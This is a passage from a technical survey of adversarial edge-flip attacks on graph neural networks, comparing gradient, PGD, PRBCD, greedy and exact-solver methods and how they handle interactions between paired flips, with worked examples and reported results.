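Averaging the gradient as an edge goes from 0 to 1 corrects for curvature with less computation. The IG-Attack of Wu and colleagues, which *A Separation Principle* lists among the gradient-based attacks, is based on this idea, and so is edge discrete sampling, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for poisoning. Their attack computes the average only for a short list of flips with the largest ordinary gradients, makes the flip with the highest average, and repeats.

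The gradient for t–u in Example 1 averages −1.25 over a = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the average approaches −1, the true single-flip effect, as the attacker uses more values. The average for u–w is 0 however many values the attacker uses, because a stays at 0 throughout. Neither flip would be likely to reach the short list anyway, because both have a gradient of zero on the clean graph.

If the two edges instead move together along the diagonal a = b, the mean slopes are +0.5 for t–u and +1.5 for u–w. They sum to +2, the exact effect of making both flips, because each average now includes half of the interaction. This can happen in the batches that Liu and colleagues use, where they count the influence of one edge on another's gradient as an error. For a pair like this one, that influence is the only sign that the flips are worth making. But an attacker can't rely on it, because the averages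 are right only if the attacker makes every flip in the batch, and the method makes only one.

The same method adds a fraction of the previous step's gradient to the current one, because gradients vary from one training run to the next. This makes the ranking more stable, but the previous gradient was computed before the latest flip, so it doesn't reflect that flip's interactions with other edge changes.

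### Optimising all flips at once

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, take a different approach. They give every node pair a value p between 0 and 1 and adjust all the values together by projected gradient descent (PGD). An absent edge gets weight p and an existing edge gets weight 1 − p, so p measures how far the attacker has carried out the flip. The attack runs as follows:

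1. Compute the gradient of the loss on this fractional graph.
2. Move every p a small step in the direction that helps the attack.
3. Project back onto the permitted region. Clip each p to the range from 0 to 1, and if the total exceeds the budget, subtract the same number from every p before clipping, so that the total equals the budget.
4. After the last iteration, treat each p as a probability, draw several random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

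The gradient in step 1 depends on other flips that the attacker is still considering. If the relaxed loss were the polynomial of exact effects, its slope for a flip f would be

α_f + Σ α_ef p_e + Σ α_efg p_e p_g + …

with e and g now running over all other flips. Each interaction counts in proportion to the current values of the flips it involves. At the clean graph every p is zero and all the interaction terms vanish, but anywhere else they can contribute.

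In Example 2, PGD with a step size of 0.5 starts from the clean graph, where the gradient is (2, 1), and its first step reaches a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gradient there is (−1.5, −2), so the next step lowers both values. After five steps PGD settles at a = 1 and b = 0, the same single flip that the greedy attacker makes.

In Example 1 the gradient is (−2a + 3b, 3a). It is zero at the clean graph, so PGD never moves if it starts there. If PGD starts from a = b = 0.1, the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), and the values go through (0.15, 0.25), (0.38, 0.48) and (0.71, 1) to (1, 1), where the score is +1. PGD has found a pair of edge changes that a greedy attacker would have no reason to start making, whether it used gradients, averages or exact scores.

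The attack succeeds partly because of curvature error. Setting a = 0.1 lowers the attacker's score by only a² = 0.01 on the fractional graph, whereas adding t–u with probability 0.1 would lower it by 0.1 on average. An attacker who maximised the average score over random draws would instead use −1 − a + 3ab, whose gradient at the same starting point is (−0.7, 0.3). The value of a would fall to zero, the gradient with respect to b would then be zero, and the attack would fail.

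*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) adapts PGD to graph transformers, networks in which every node can use information from every other node and the graph enters partly through quantities such as distances. It requires the relaxed model to agree with the original on every actual graph, change continuously in between, and take little compute to evaluate. Both −1 − a² + 3ab and −1 − a + 3ab meet these requirements for Example 1, but PGD finds the pair with one and misses it with the other.

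One of Foth and colleagues' own relaxations gives no signal for some pairs of edges over a wide range of edge weights. Graphormer, one of the transformers they attack, uses the shortest-path distance between nodes, and they give an edge of weight p the length 1/p. Two new edges of weight p then form a path of length 2/p, which is shorter than an existing six-step path only when p exceeds 1/3. Below that weight, the distance provides no gradient toward either edge.

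### Where the optimisation starts

PGD can solve Example 1 from one starting point and not from another, so it matters where published attacks start. Xu and colleagues leave the starting values as an input. Geisler and colleagues write zeros in their pseudocode, but their appendix requires every value to be small and non-zero, because some software for sparse matrices deletes edges of weight zero and because a non-zero value makes it easy to tell removals from additions. Non-zero values also keep the attack from starting exactly at the point where every interaction vanishes.

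Starting from a = b = 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.1, PGD with the same step size needs 23 steps rather than four to reach the pair in Example 1. This delay would hardly matter if no other edge flips were competing with the pair.

Suppose there are two more flips, c and d, which each add 0.2 to the score and interact with no other flip. The best use of two flips is still t–u and u–w, for a score of +1, while c and d would give −0.6. If all four values start at 0.1, PGD finds the best pair in five steps. If they start at 10⁻⁷, c and d rise by 0.1 per step and fill the budget after ten steps, while a and b are still below 0.001. The projection then subtracts enough from every value to keep the total at two, which returns a and b to zero. PGD ends with c and d, and the network still labels the target correctly.

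On a real graph, the attacker can't start with larger values because they must add up to no more than the budget. CoraML has 3,946,645 node pairs, so with a budget of 76 flips, a uniform start can't exceed 0.00002 per pair. PGD still chooses c and d from that start. The relaxed gradient contains the interaction between t–u and u–w, but the term is so small at first that flips that help the attack immediately use up the budget before the term can grow.

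*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem. Its Differentiable Graph Attack also starts close to the clean graph, with a small constant added to every entry of A, but it doesn't enforce the budget while it optimises, so flips don't crowd each other out through a projection. At each step the attacker samples a sparse graph from the current values and takes the gradient there, so the gradient for one edge includes its interactions with the other edges in the sample. The attacker applies the budget only at the end, by drawing δ flips at random several times, favouring those whose values changed most, and keeping the best draw. That draw can still include one flip from an interacting pair and leave out the other.

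### What PRBCD loses

Geisler and colleagues' main attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), saves memory on large graphs by running PGD on a random block of node pairs at a time. After each PGD step, the attacker replaces the pairs in the block whose values are zero. If more than half are above zero, the attacker keeps the half with the highest values and replaces the rest. After a set number of iterations, the block stays fixed and the attacker fine-tunes the values with a shrinking step size. The attack keeps the values from the iteration with the highest loss.

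A flip that is useful alone needs to enter the block only once, because its value will then grow and keep it there. A pair like the one in Example 1 needs both members in the block at the same time. If only u–w is in the block, its slope is zero, and if only t–u is there, its slope is slightly negative and its value shrinks, so the attacker soon discards either flip. A block of 500,000 node pairs covers 12.7% of CoraML, so it holds both members of a given pair in about 1.6% of draws. Even if each of 50 successive iterations drew a new block, the probability of drawing both members together at least once would be only about 55%, and the attacker might still discard them in favor of flips that are useful alone. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a block of the same size holds both members about once in a billion draws.

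Geisler and colleagues found that on small graphs, PRBCD did about as well as PGD on all node pairs over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where running more iterations helped. Using blocks may therefore miss some pairs of flips without weakening the attack much, either because other flips can take their place or because PGD rarely finds such pairs anyway. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

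The attacker must also turn fractions back into flips. Drawing each flip independently can separate flips that are useful only together. If ten separate pairs each have both values at 0.8, one draw has about a 1% chance of keeping all ten intact, and 20 draws have about a 21% chance of doing so at least once. Draws that exceed the budget don't count, which lowers the chance further. Geisler and colleagues therefore add one candidate to the random draws, the set of δ flips with the highest values. This works well when the values are close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, the cut-off can fall between two partners. In Example 1, keeping t–u without u–w gives a score of −2, which is lower than with no attack.

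Finally, gradient ascent can stop at a set of flips that no small adjustment improves. In the version of Example 2 where u–w is worth 1.2, the best choice is u–w alone, which scores +0.7, but PGD from the clean graph settles on t–u alone, which scores +0.5. The value of a rises faster at first because its slope is 2, twice its true effect. Once a passes 0.4, the interaction makes the slope of u–w negative. The gradient includes the interaction here, and the interaction keeps PGD at the worse solution.

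Geisler and colleagues state that their attacks are not guaranteed to come close to the optimum. They also advise users to monitor the relaxation error, which is the difference that arises from converting fractional values to actual flips.

### How far the claim holds

The table shows how the attacks do on the two examples when the attacker may stop early.

| Attack | Interactions included in a flip's score | Example 1 | Example 2 |
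|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking on the clean graph | None | No flips, −1 | Both flips, −1.5 |
| Greedy, by gradient | With flips already made | No flips, −1 | t–u, +0.5 |
| Greedy, by exact effect | With flips already made | No flips, −1 | Either flip, +0.5 |
| PGD from the clean graph | With all other flips, weighted by their current values | No flips, −1 | t–u, +0.5 |
| PGD from a = b = 0.1 | With all other flips, weighted by their current values | Both flips, +1 | t–u, +0.5 |

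The gradient at the clean graph therefore ignores interactions entirely. In a greedy attack, the gradient ignores only interactions among flips that the attacker hasn't made yet. In PGD and PRBCD, the gradient at a fractional point does include interactions. But these attacks start where the interaction terms are close to zero, so they tend to miss combinations of flips that do little separately. They cope much better with flips that work separately but fail together, because the conflict appears in the gradient as soon as one of the flips has a substantial value.

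Recent papers don't always make this distinction. *ATEX-CF* (2026), which uses attacks to help explain a model's predictions, expects PGD to choose mainly among the edges with the largest single-edge gradients and to add the one with the strongest gradient first. In Example 2, PGD selects the flip with the larger gradient but not the other flip, which a ranking would put second. In Example 1, both gradients are zero on the clean graph, but PGD can still select both flips.

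Relaxed gradient solvers take more interactions into account than the classical greedy method, but that doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. In Geisler and colleagues' tests on CoraML, a greedy gradient attack did slightly more damage to an ordinary GCN than the relaxed solver PGD. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) therefore overstates the advantage of relaxed solvers when it describes them as much better than the greedy method.

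This distinction matters for Akhondzadeh and colleagues' argument for search. They treat PRBCD as the previous state-of-the-art gradient attack, but its gradients do contain interactions, so a search could beat it because of better rounding, a better loss or a wider choice of flips. The older attacks are also still used to test robustness. *TrustGLM* (2025), for instance, uses Nettack and PRBCD to test graph classifiers built on language models, so its robustness estimates will also leave out any pairs that these two attacks miss.

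## When choosing edges one at a time is provably enough, and what exact solvers add

A greedy attack ignores interactions with flips it has not made yet. How much this can weaken the attack depends on the signs of those interactions. If they are all zero, there is no reduction in the attack's effect. If none is positive and no flip ever hurts the attack, the reduction has a fixed limit, but if some are positive, there may be no limit. These general results about choosing sets assume that the attacker measures each flip's exact effect on the current graph. An attacker who uses gradients also faces curvature error.

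### Additive, overlapping and complementary flips

If edge flips don't interact, ranking them once by their exact individual effects gives the best set for any budget. For example, if three flips raise the loss by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the budget is two, the best set is the first two, which together raise the loss by 0.8.

Now suppose the flips overlap. Flip P causes errors on nodes 1, 2 and 3, flip Q on nodes 4, 5 and 6, and flip R on nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5. A greedy attacker who can make two flips picks R first, for four errors, then P or Q, for a total of five. P and Q together would have caused six. The loss here is monotone, meaning another flip never lowers it. It is also submodular, meaning that making other flips first never increases the amount a flip adds to the loss. Equivalently, no pair of flips has a positive interaction, whatever flips the attacker has already made.

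For a loss with both properties, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. Suppose the attacker's gain is below the optimum by some gap. Adding all δ optimal flips now would close the gap, and without positive interactions their separate gains sum to at least the gap. The best single flip therefore closes at least 1/δ of the gap. After δ steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/δ)^δ of the original, which is below 1/e. For two flips the guarantee is 75%, and the attacker above reached 83%.

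This argument fails when flips are complementary. Suppose flipping e or f alone causes no errors but flipping both causes 100, as can happen when a path needs both edges, while flipping g alone causes one error. A greedy attacker with a budget of two flips g first, gains nothing from its second flip, and ends with one error instead of 100. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes the greedy result an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible one.

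Edge changes in a GCN can weaken or strengthen each other's effects. In the averaging example, each added neighbour helped the attack less than the one before, but removing an old neighbour helped only in combination with an addition. A GCN's loss is therefore not submodular in general, even with one target and one layer.

### Submodularity for features, but not for edges

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, proved submodularity for an attack on GNNs, but their attacker picks a few nodes and adds the same fixed vector to the features of each, without changing any edges.

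The proof assumes that every ReLU switches on at random, independently and with the same probability, which makes the average network linear in the features. Each chosen node i then adds a fixed amount to the score of every node j, proportional to the chance that a random walk from j ends at i. The network mislabels j once the total passes j's threshold.

Two chosen nodes can still complement each other when the threshold is fixed. If each contributes 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, neither causes an error alone but both do together. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the model, so they avoid this problem by treating the thresholds as random and maximising the expected number of errors. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, one node causes the error with probability 0.6 and two with probability 1, so the second adds only 0.4. This expected number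 is submodular whenever larger positive thresholds are no more likely than smaller ones.

This doesn't carry over to edge flips. An attacker who knows the model also knows the thresholds, so there is nothing to average over. More importantly, flipping an edge changes the random walk, so the contributions are no longer fixed.

In *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021) study edges directly but replace the GNN's loss with a substitute. Their attacker tries to change which nodes lie within k steps of the target, as measured by the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of nodes that the old and new neighbourhoods have in common. They show that this objective is neither monotone nor submodular, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. The two additions in Example 1 illustrate the failure of submodularity if the target counts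 as part of its own neighbourhood. Adding t–u alone gives a distance of 1/2, adding u–w alone gives 0, and adding both gives 2/3, which is more than the sum of the separate distances.

They also argue that finding the best edges is NP-hard for k = 2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always find them unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a target with no edges and likewise works only if the target belongs to its own neighbourhood. Otherwise, any added edge already gives the maximum distance of 1.

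Greedy choice still worked well in their experiments, even without the guarantee. On ten targets, greedy optimisation of a smooth version of the objective beat their own attack, which they had trained to anticipate later flips, by about 20%, but it took more than 10,000 times as long.

*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a proposition that choosing edges by gradient is not guaranteed even to improve the attacker's objective. The paper proposes a sequential score that provably does improve it, but steady improvement does not establish how far the resulting set of edges is from the best one.

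### An exception for PageRank models

In one setting, repeated greedy choice finds the exact optimum for edge flips, even with complements. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, study a network that scores each node from its own features and then averages the scores along a random walk, as in PageRank. The graph is directed, and the attacker may change a limited number of outgoing edges at each node, with no limit on the total.

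Their algorithm computes the averaged score of every node. For each node, it then adds links to nodes that score above the average of that node's current neighbours, or drops links to nodes that score below it, taking the largest improvements the node's local budget allows. It then recomputes the scores and chooses the whole set of changes again, repeating until the set stops changing.

A directed version of Example 1 shows how the algorithm finds a complementary pair of edges. Nodes t, u and w have their own scores of −1, −2 and 12, and a positive averaged score means the wrong label. Each node keeps an edge to itself, and the walk continues with probability one half at each step. Adding t→u alone lowers t's averaged score from −1 to −1.33, and adding u→w alone leaves it at −1, so a greedy attack on t finds no edge that helps. The algorithm adds u→w in its first round because w scores higher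 than u, which raises u's averaged score to 2.67. In the second round it adds t→u, which raises t's averaged score to +0.22 and changes its label.

The method works because it judges each edge by its effect on the node u where the edge starts, and raising u's score never lowers the scores of nodes that link to u. The same edges are optimal for every target, so one run per pair of classes covers the whole graph. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the result to attacks that weight additions and deletions differently.

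An overall budget removes the guarantee, since each flip at u leaves one fewer for the other nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem is then NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can also get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in both the graph size and the required precision. The argument also doesn't apply to an undirected GCN, because each flip changes the neighbours of both endpoints.

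### Hardness for ordinary message passing

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that finding a successful set of edge flips is NP-complete even for one fixed two-layer network. The proof uses a target node whose label changes only if the features of its remaining neighbours sum to exactly zero. Deciding which edges to delete then amounts to subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

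A small example shows how greedy choice fails. Suppose the neighbours have features 4, 5, 6 and −6, which sum to 9, and the attacker can make up to three deletions to bring the sum to zero. The greedy attacker deletes the 6, bringing the sum to 3, then the 4, bringing it to −1. No further deletion reaches zero. Deleting only the 4 and the 5 would have brought the sum to zero.

Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers can be very large, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for graphs with simple word features. A worst-case result also doesn't imply that greedy attacks do badly on citation graphs.

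### How exact solvers account for every interaction

Exact solvers work with the network's own equations instead of scoring flips separately. In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write these equations as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each edge has a 0/1 variable that multiplies the neighbour's features in each layer, which gives products like the 3ab of Example 1. Their solver, SCIP-MPNN, replaces each product with a new variable and four linear inequalities. These force the new variable to equal the neighbour's feature if the edge is present and zero if it is absent. Each ReLU also has a 0/1 variable that records whether it is on.

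The solver fixes edges one at a time and computes a bound on the margin that holds however the remaining edges are set. If the bound shows that no attack is possible, the solver discards every graph that shares those fixed edges. Within one layer that sums over neighbours, if each neighbour's features have a fixed range, each edge contributes a separate term, so the worst case for q flips is the sum of the q most harmful terms. This sum only bounds the true optimum, because the features may not all be able to reach their extremes together.

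GNNev, the solver in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025), reduces the work by starting with only the last layer and bounds on its inputs. It adds an earlier layer only if an attack still looks possible. It also handles networks that take the mean or maximum over neighbours. RobLight, by Lu and colleagues, replaces the general-purpose optimiser with two quick checks on a graph in which only some edges have been decided. The first checks whether leaving the undecided edges unchanged already gives a wrong label, and the second checks whether bounds rule out a wrong label. If neither check is conclusive, RobLight fixes another edge as present or absent, preferably one near the target, and repeats the checks.

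The table gives results for networks that sum their neighbours' features.

| Solver | Layers | Data | Changes allowed | Largest budget | Cases solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN | 2 | Cora, 2,708 nodes | Deletions | 10 | All | Under a second |
| GNNev | 3 | Cora | Deletions | 2 | All | At most 40 s each |
| RobLight | 4 | Cora | Deletions | 10 | 10,826 of 10,832 | 0.22 s on average |
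| SCIP-MPNN | 3 | ENZYMES, about 33 nodes per graph | Both | 10% of edges | 5,831 of 5,915 | 231 s on average |
| RobLight | Up to 4 | ENZYMES | Both | 5 | 3,556 of 3,600 | 3.7 s on average |

The rows are not directly comparable because the SCIP-MPNN and GNNev tests shown here consider only one wrong class per case, while the RobLight tests consider every wrong class. On RobLight's Cora cases, GNNev solved 8,122 of 10,832 within the limit of five minutes per case.

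Whether a solver's result is exact also depends on the software. Hojny and colleagues excluded 85 of 6,000 ENZYMES cases and 291 of 1,880 cases from a second set of molecules because the optimisers they used returned conflicting results.

The main limitation is that the Cora results cover only deletions. A paper with three links has three edges to delete but about 2,700 to add, and each addition can bring new nodes into range. GNNev allows additions only from a short list sampled in advance, and its running time grows quickly as the list gets longer. Exact solvers therefore mostly can't check pairs of additions like the one in Example 1 on citation graphs. Lu and colleagues know of no tool that reports exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 hidden units per layer.

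Within these limits, RobLight can compute the exact number of deletions needed to change each node's label. For a four-layer network with mean aggregation on Cora, it found 1,284 nodes whose label deletions could change. One deletion was enough for 535 of them. The other 749 changed label only when at least two edges were deleted together, which is an interaction in accuracy. The effects of these deletions on the margin may still be additive, in which case a greedy attacker would find those deletions.

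### Certificates as ceilings on every attack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no set of edge flips within the budget changes a node's label.

In the Cora results above, 1,815 of the 2,708 nodes keep their predicted label under any two deletions, so no pair of deletions can change more than 893 labels. The true maximum for a global attack is probably far lower, because this bound allows a different pair for each node, while a global attacker has to use one pair for all of them.

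Some certificates avoid solving for interactions by changing the classifier. *AGNNCert* (2025) assigns each edge to exactly one of several subgraphs, classifies each subgraph separately and takes a vote, so a flip can change at most one vote. If the leading class has 40 votes and the next has 20, nine flips cannot change the label, however they interact. The proof covers this voting classifier, not an ordinary GCN.

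Exact solvers could also help measure how far greedy attacks fall short of the optimum. A study could run greedy, gradient and search attacks on nodes for which a solver has found the minimum number of flips, and count how often each attack needs more. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The papers introducing these solvers compare them with one another, and the exhaustive test by Dai and colleagues covered only single deletions.

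In a set of comparable cases on Cora, with a budget of ten deletions, RobLight took an average of 0.06 seconds to find an attack where one existed and 1.02 seconds to prove that none did. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the first of its quick checks, which usually finds an attack early. This suggests that successful sets of deletions are often easy to find, at least when the budget is larger than the minimum needed. Additions may be different because they can create new paths.

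## Measurements of single and paired flips on real graphs

Worked examples show that flips can interact, but not how strongly they interact in a trained network on a real graph. A few researchers have changed edges on real graphs and compared the resulting loss with the gradient's prediction. Most changed one edge at a time, which measures curvature error rather than interactions.

### One flip at a time

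Zügner and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their paper on Nettack. They changed single entries of the adjacency matrix and plotted the actual change in loss against the gradient. The gradient often predicted the change poorly, and in two of the plots it had the wrong sign. The slides for their talk show the error as the gap between the true loss with the edge present and the loss predicted by extending the slope at "no edge" in a straight line.

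A little curvature is enough to give the gradient the opposite sign from a flip's actual effect. In the simplified score from the worked examples, suppose the attacker links a target with value −1 to a node with value 0.25. The score changes by 0.5a − a², where a is the weight of the new edge. The slope at a = 0 is +0.5, but adding the full edge (a = 1) lowers the score by 0.5. The new neighbour slightly favours the wrong class, but the edge also carries the target's own right-class value back to it. This second effect grows with the square of the weight, so the gradient at zero misses it.

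The plots illustrate the problem for a few entries but don't show how often it occurs. Zügner and colleagues' attack results are indirect evidence that such errors matter. They compared Nettack with a gradient baseline, giving each attack two more changes than the target has links. The table shows the share of targets that the model still labelled correctly after the attack. It covers only cases where both attacks could change only edges, because DeepWalk learns from links alone and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, has no node features.

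| Model and graph | No attack | Gradient baseline | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, CoraML | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer | 71% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepWalk, PolBlogs | 63% | 37% | 6% |
| GCN, PolBlogs | 93% | 41% | 6% |

Curvature may not explain the whole difference. Every flipped edge in these attacks connects to the target node, so the flips can interact. Nettack rescores its candidates after each flip, but Zügner and colleagues don't specify whether the baseline does.

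In their 2022 study of poisoning attacks, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of four example edges varied smoothly as the edge weight moved between 0 and 1. For three of the edges, the gradient at the edge's current state was higher than its average over the interval, and for the fourth it was lower. Curvature error can therefore make a flip look better or worse than it is, and an attacker can't correct for it by scaling all gradients down.

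Liu and colleagues also measured an error that comes from training. They trained the substitute model 500 times on the same graph from different starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The first edge's gradient averaged about 0.007 and the second's about 0.004, and attacking the first edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trains the model once may rank the edges wrongly. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If both gradients varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.002, the ranking would be wrong in about 14% of runs.

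These two errors seem to weaken the attack by about the same amount. Liu and colleagues tested their attack on four graphs and two types of victim model with a 5% budget. Without the step that averages gradients over the interval, the victims' accuracy was 0.8 points higher on average, meaning a weaker attack. Without the momentum term, which smooths out differences between training runs, it was 0.9 points higher. Their complete attack lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points more than the stronger version of Metattack. Both errors affect even an attacker who makes only one flip, so these gains don't show that interactions matter.

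### Two flips at the same node

The most direct evidence on pairs comes from an appendix to the EvA paper. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on CoraML. For a given node i, they drew random nodes j and v and examined the flips i–j and i–v, because flips that share a node are more likely to interact. They looked for single flips that move the loss in the opposite direction to the one the gradient predicts. They also looked for pairs in which each flip alone moves the loss in one direction, but both together move it in the other.

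They found several cases of both events for every node in CoraML and plotted a random subset. Sign reversals therefore occur in a trained network on a real graph, and not just at a few unusual nodes. In each reversal, the interaction between the two flips must be larger than their individual effects combined.

The experiment doesn't show how common reversals are. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say they designed it to demonstrate that reversals are not rare, but in the 2025 version of the paper they give neither a rate nor the number of pairs they drew. Each node in CoraML has 3.9 million pairs of possible flips. Five reversals would be a serious problem for gradient attacks if they came from 100 draws, but might not matter if they came from 100,000. Some reversals are also too small to matter. If two flips each raise the loss by 0.001 and together lower it by 0.001, they count as a reversal,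 but no attacker would want either flip for so small a gain.

A count would also need to separate pairs of flips that harm the attack only when made together, which a greedy attacker can usually avoid, from pairs that help it only when made together, which such an attacker tends to miss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention reversals in both directions but don't count either kind.

Reversals occurred under both tanh-margin and cross-entropy, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem. For a single node, the tanh-margin always rises when the margin falls, so any reversal in one is a reversal in the other. Cross-entropy usually moves the same way. The agreement rules out the flattening of the tanh function as the cause when the loss covers one node, but it doesn't establish that the network combines the two edges in a non-additive way. Suppose two wrong classes, B and C, have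 the same score as the right class. One flip raises B by 1 and lowers C by 2, and another lowers B by 2 and raises C by 1. Each flip alone puts a wrong class ahead by 1. Together they leave both wrong classes behind by 1, even though their effects on the class scores add. Cross-entropy also reverses in this example. It starts at 1.10, rises to 1.35 after either flip and falls to 0.55 after both.

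### Ten to a hundred insertions

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* tests predictions for larger sets of edge edits. An influence function estimates how a change to the training data would alter a model's loss, without retraining the model. The first part of the paper's estimate is the sum of single-edge gradients, which covers the direct effect of the edits on the messages between nodes. The second part covers the change in the model's weights. It can include some interactions between edits because it uses the training gradient on the graph with all the edits in place.

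For single edits on Cora with a four-layer GCN, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was as high as 0.95. When the researchers inserted 10, 20 or 100 edges at once, their predictions of the change in validation loss became less accurate as the sets grew, but the correlation was still 0.84 for 100 insertions. They attribute the decline to larger weight changes, which a first-order estimate approximates poorly. The actual effects in this test include the effects of fine-tuning after the edits, so they are not the effects on a fixed model.

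A correlation of 0.84 suggests that interactions don't overwhelm the separate effects, at least for these sets. However, the study samples its candidate edges at random. Among 100 random insertions on Cora, only about seven of the 4,950 pairs would share a node, so strong interactions had little chance to appear. An error that is the same for every set also wouldn't change the correlation. For example, if interactions reduced the effect of every set of 100 insertions by 0.3, an attacker relying on the predictions would overestimate every attack by 0.3.

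The same study builds an attack that makes the edits with the highest influence scores. With 5% of edges changed, this attack left accuracy at 78.4% on Cora, against 78.7% for PRBCD, and it lowered accuracy by about one point more than PRBCD on Citeseer and Pubmed. So an attack that scores each edit separately can match one whose gradients include some interactions. The comparison is confounded, though, because the influence scores also account for changes in the model's weights, which PRBCD was not designed to predict.

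### How often an attacker's flips share a node

Liu and colleagues score candidate edges in batches of 16, assuming that two edges in a batch will very rarely share a node. This is nearly right for random pairs, since two random flips on CoraML share a node with probability 0.14%. But a batch of 16 contains 120 pairs, so about one random batch in six would contain at least one pair that shares a node. These probabilities rise quickly if the flips concentrate on a few nodes. In the table, one end of each flip is assumed to fall on a random member of some group and the other on any node in the graph.

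| Where the flips end | Chance that two flips share a node | Chance that a batch of 16 contains such a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in CoraML | 0.14% | 16% |
| One end among 281 nodes, a tenth of the graph | 0.46% | 43% |
| One end among 50 vulnerable nodes | 2.1% | 94% |
| One end always at the same target | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues take their batches from the 64 candidates with the largest gradients, not from all node pairs at random, and large gradients tend to cluster. If a node has few neighbours and is close to changing label, linking it to almost any node of the wrong class has a large effect on the loss. Most classes in CoraML have hundreds of nodes, so one vulnerable node can appear in many of the top candidates.

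Akhondzadeh and colleagues found signs of such concentration in finished attacks. With a 10% budget and ten random seeds, both EvA and PRBCD spent most of their flips on low-degree nodes, although EvA used more of its budget on high-degree nodes than PRBCD did. These flips could still involve different nodes, because a citation graph has many low-degree nodes. But they also counted the nodes whose degree grew by more than half, and PRBCD produced more of them than EvA. A node with two or more neighbours must gain at least two edges to grow this much, and those edges share the node.

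Flips can also interact without sharing a node, because a flip at u and a flip at y both change the weight of an existing edge u–y. On CoraML, about 0.8% of random pairs of flips interact this way, several times as many as share a node. But the interaction is usually weak. If u and y each have three neighbours, the edge's weight is 0.25. Adding an edge at one end reduces it to 0.224, and adding one at each end reduces it to 0.20, so the interaction is about a tenth of either separate effect.

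The batching argument therefore doesn't hold for the flips that attackers prefer, but the resulting error may still be small. When the attacker splits 64 candidates into four batches, two particular candidates fall into the same batch 24% of the time, so most interactions between candidates don't affect their scores. Averaging gradients also improved the attack in seven of eight tests, even with batching. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison of batches of 16 with batches of one, which would have measured the error directly.

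### A measurement that would settle the question

None of these studies measures how common or how large interactions are among the flips that attacks choose. To measure this, a researcher could run several attacks against the same trained GCN on CoraML, save each final set of flips, and compute the loss on the original graph, after each flip alone and after each pair. A set of 76 flips has 2,850 pairs, so it would require about 2,900 predictions. EvA with its usual settings evaluates 512,000 candidate sets (1,024 in each of 500 steps), so measuring one set of flips would take less than 1% of the computation of one EvA run.

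The results would give the full distribution of pairwise interactions, including the share that reverse the sign of both separate effects. Comparing the sum of the single-flip effects with the effect of all 76 flips together would show how much interactions contribute overall, and subtracting the pairwise interactions would leave the part due to larger groups. The researcher should repeat the test by removing flips from the finished set, since a pair can interact differently once the other 74 flips are in place. Reporting interactions in the margin separately from those in accuracy would also help.

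Finished attacks don't include the pairs the attacker missed, so the study would also need a search that doesn't depend on gradients. For a single target in CoraML, trying all 3.9 million pairs in which both flips touch the target takes about as many predictions as eight EvA runs. Comparing the best pair with a greedy attacker's choice for a few dozen targets would directly measure how much greedy choice loses with a budget of two flips. Pairs like the one in Example 1, where only one flip touches the target, would need a wider search.

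Poisoning attacks are harder to measure because the loss changes from one training run to the next. An interaction combines four losses, so if their random errors are independent, the interaction's standard deviation is twice that of a single loss. If each loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, measuring an interaction with a standard error of 0.001 would take 400 training runs on each of the four graphs. Using the same starting weights for all four graphs would probably cancel some of the noise and reduce the number of runs needed.

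## How search-based attacks evaluate whole sets of flips

A search-based attack proposes a complete set of flips, applies all of them to the graph, runs the model once and records the loss. In terms of the polynomial expansion, this measures the sum of every single-flip effect and every interaction among the flips in the set. The measurement has no curvature error because no edge ever has a fractional weight. Trying both flips together gives +1 in Example 1 and −1.5 in Example 2. Both values are exact, and both are the opposite of what you would expect from the separate flips.

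A search-based attack needs one forward pass for each set of flips, and each pass yields a single number. If a set of 76 flips causes 20 errors, the attacker can't tell which flips caused them or whether half of the set was useless. A backward pass, by contrast, yields a slope for every node pair. The attacker therefore needs a good rule for choosing which sets to try next, because an interaction between two flips affects the search only if both are in the same set.

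### Early search attacks

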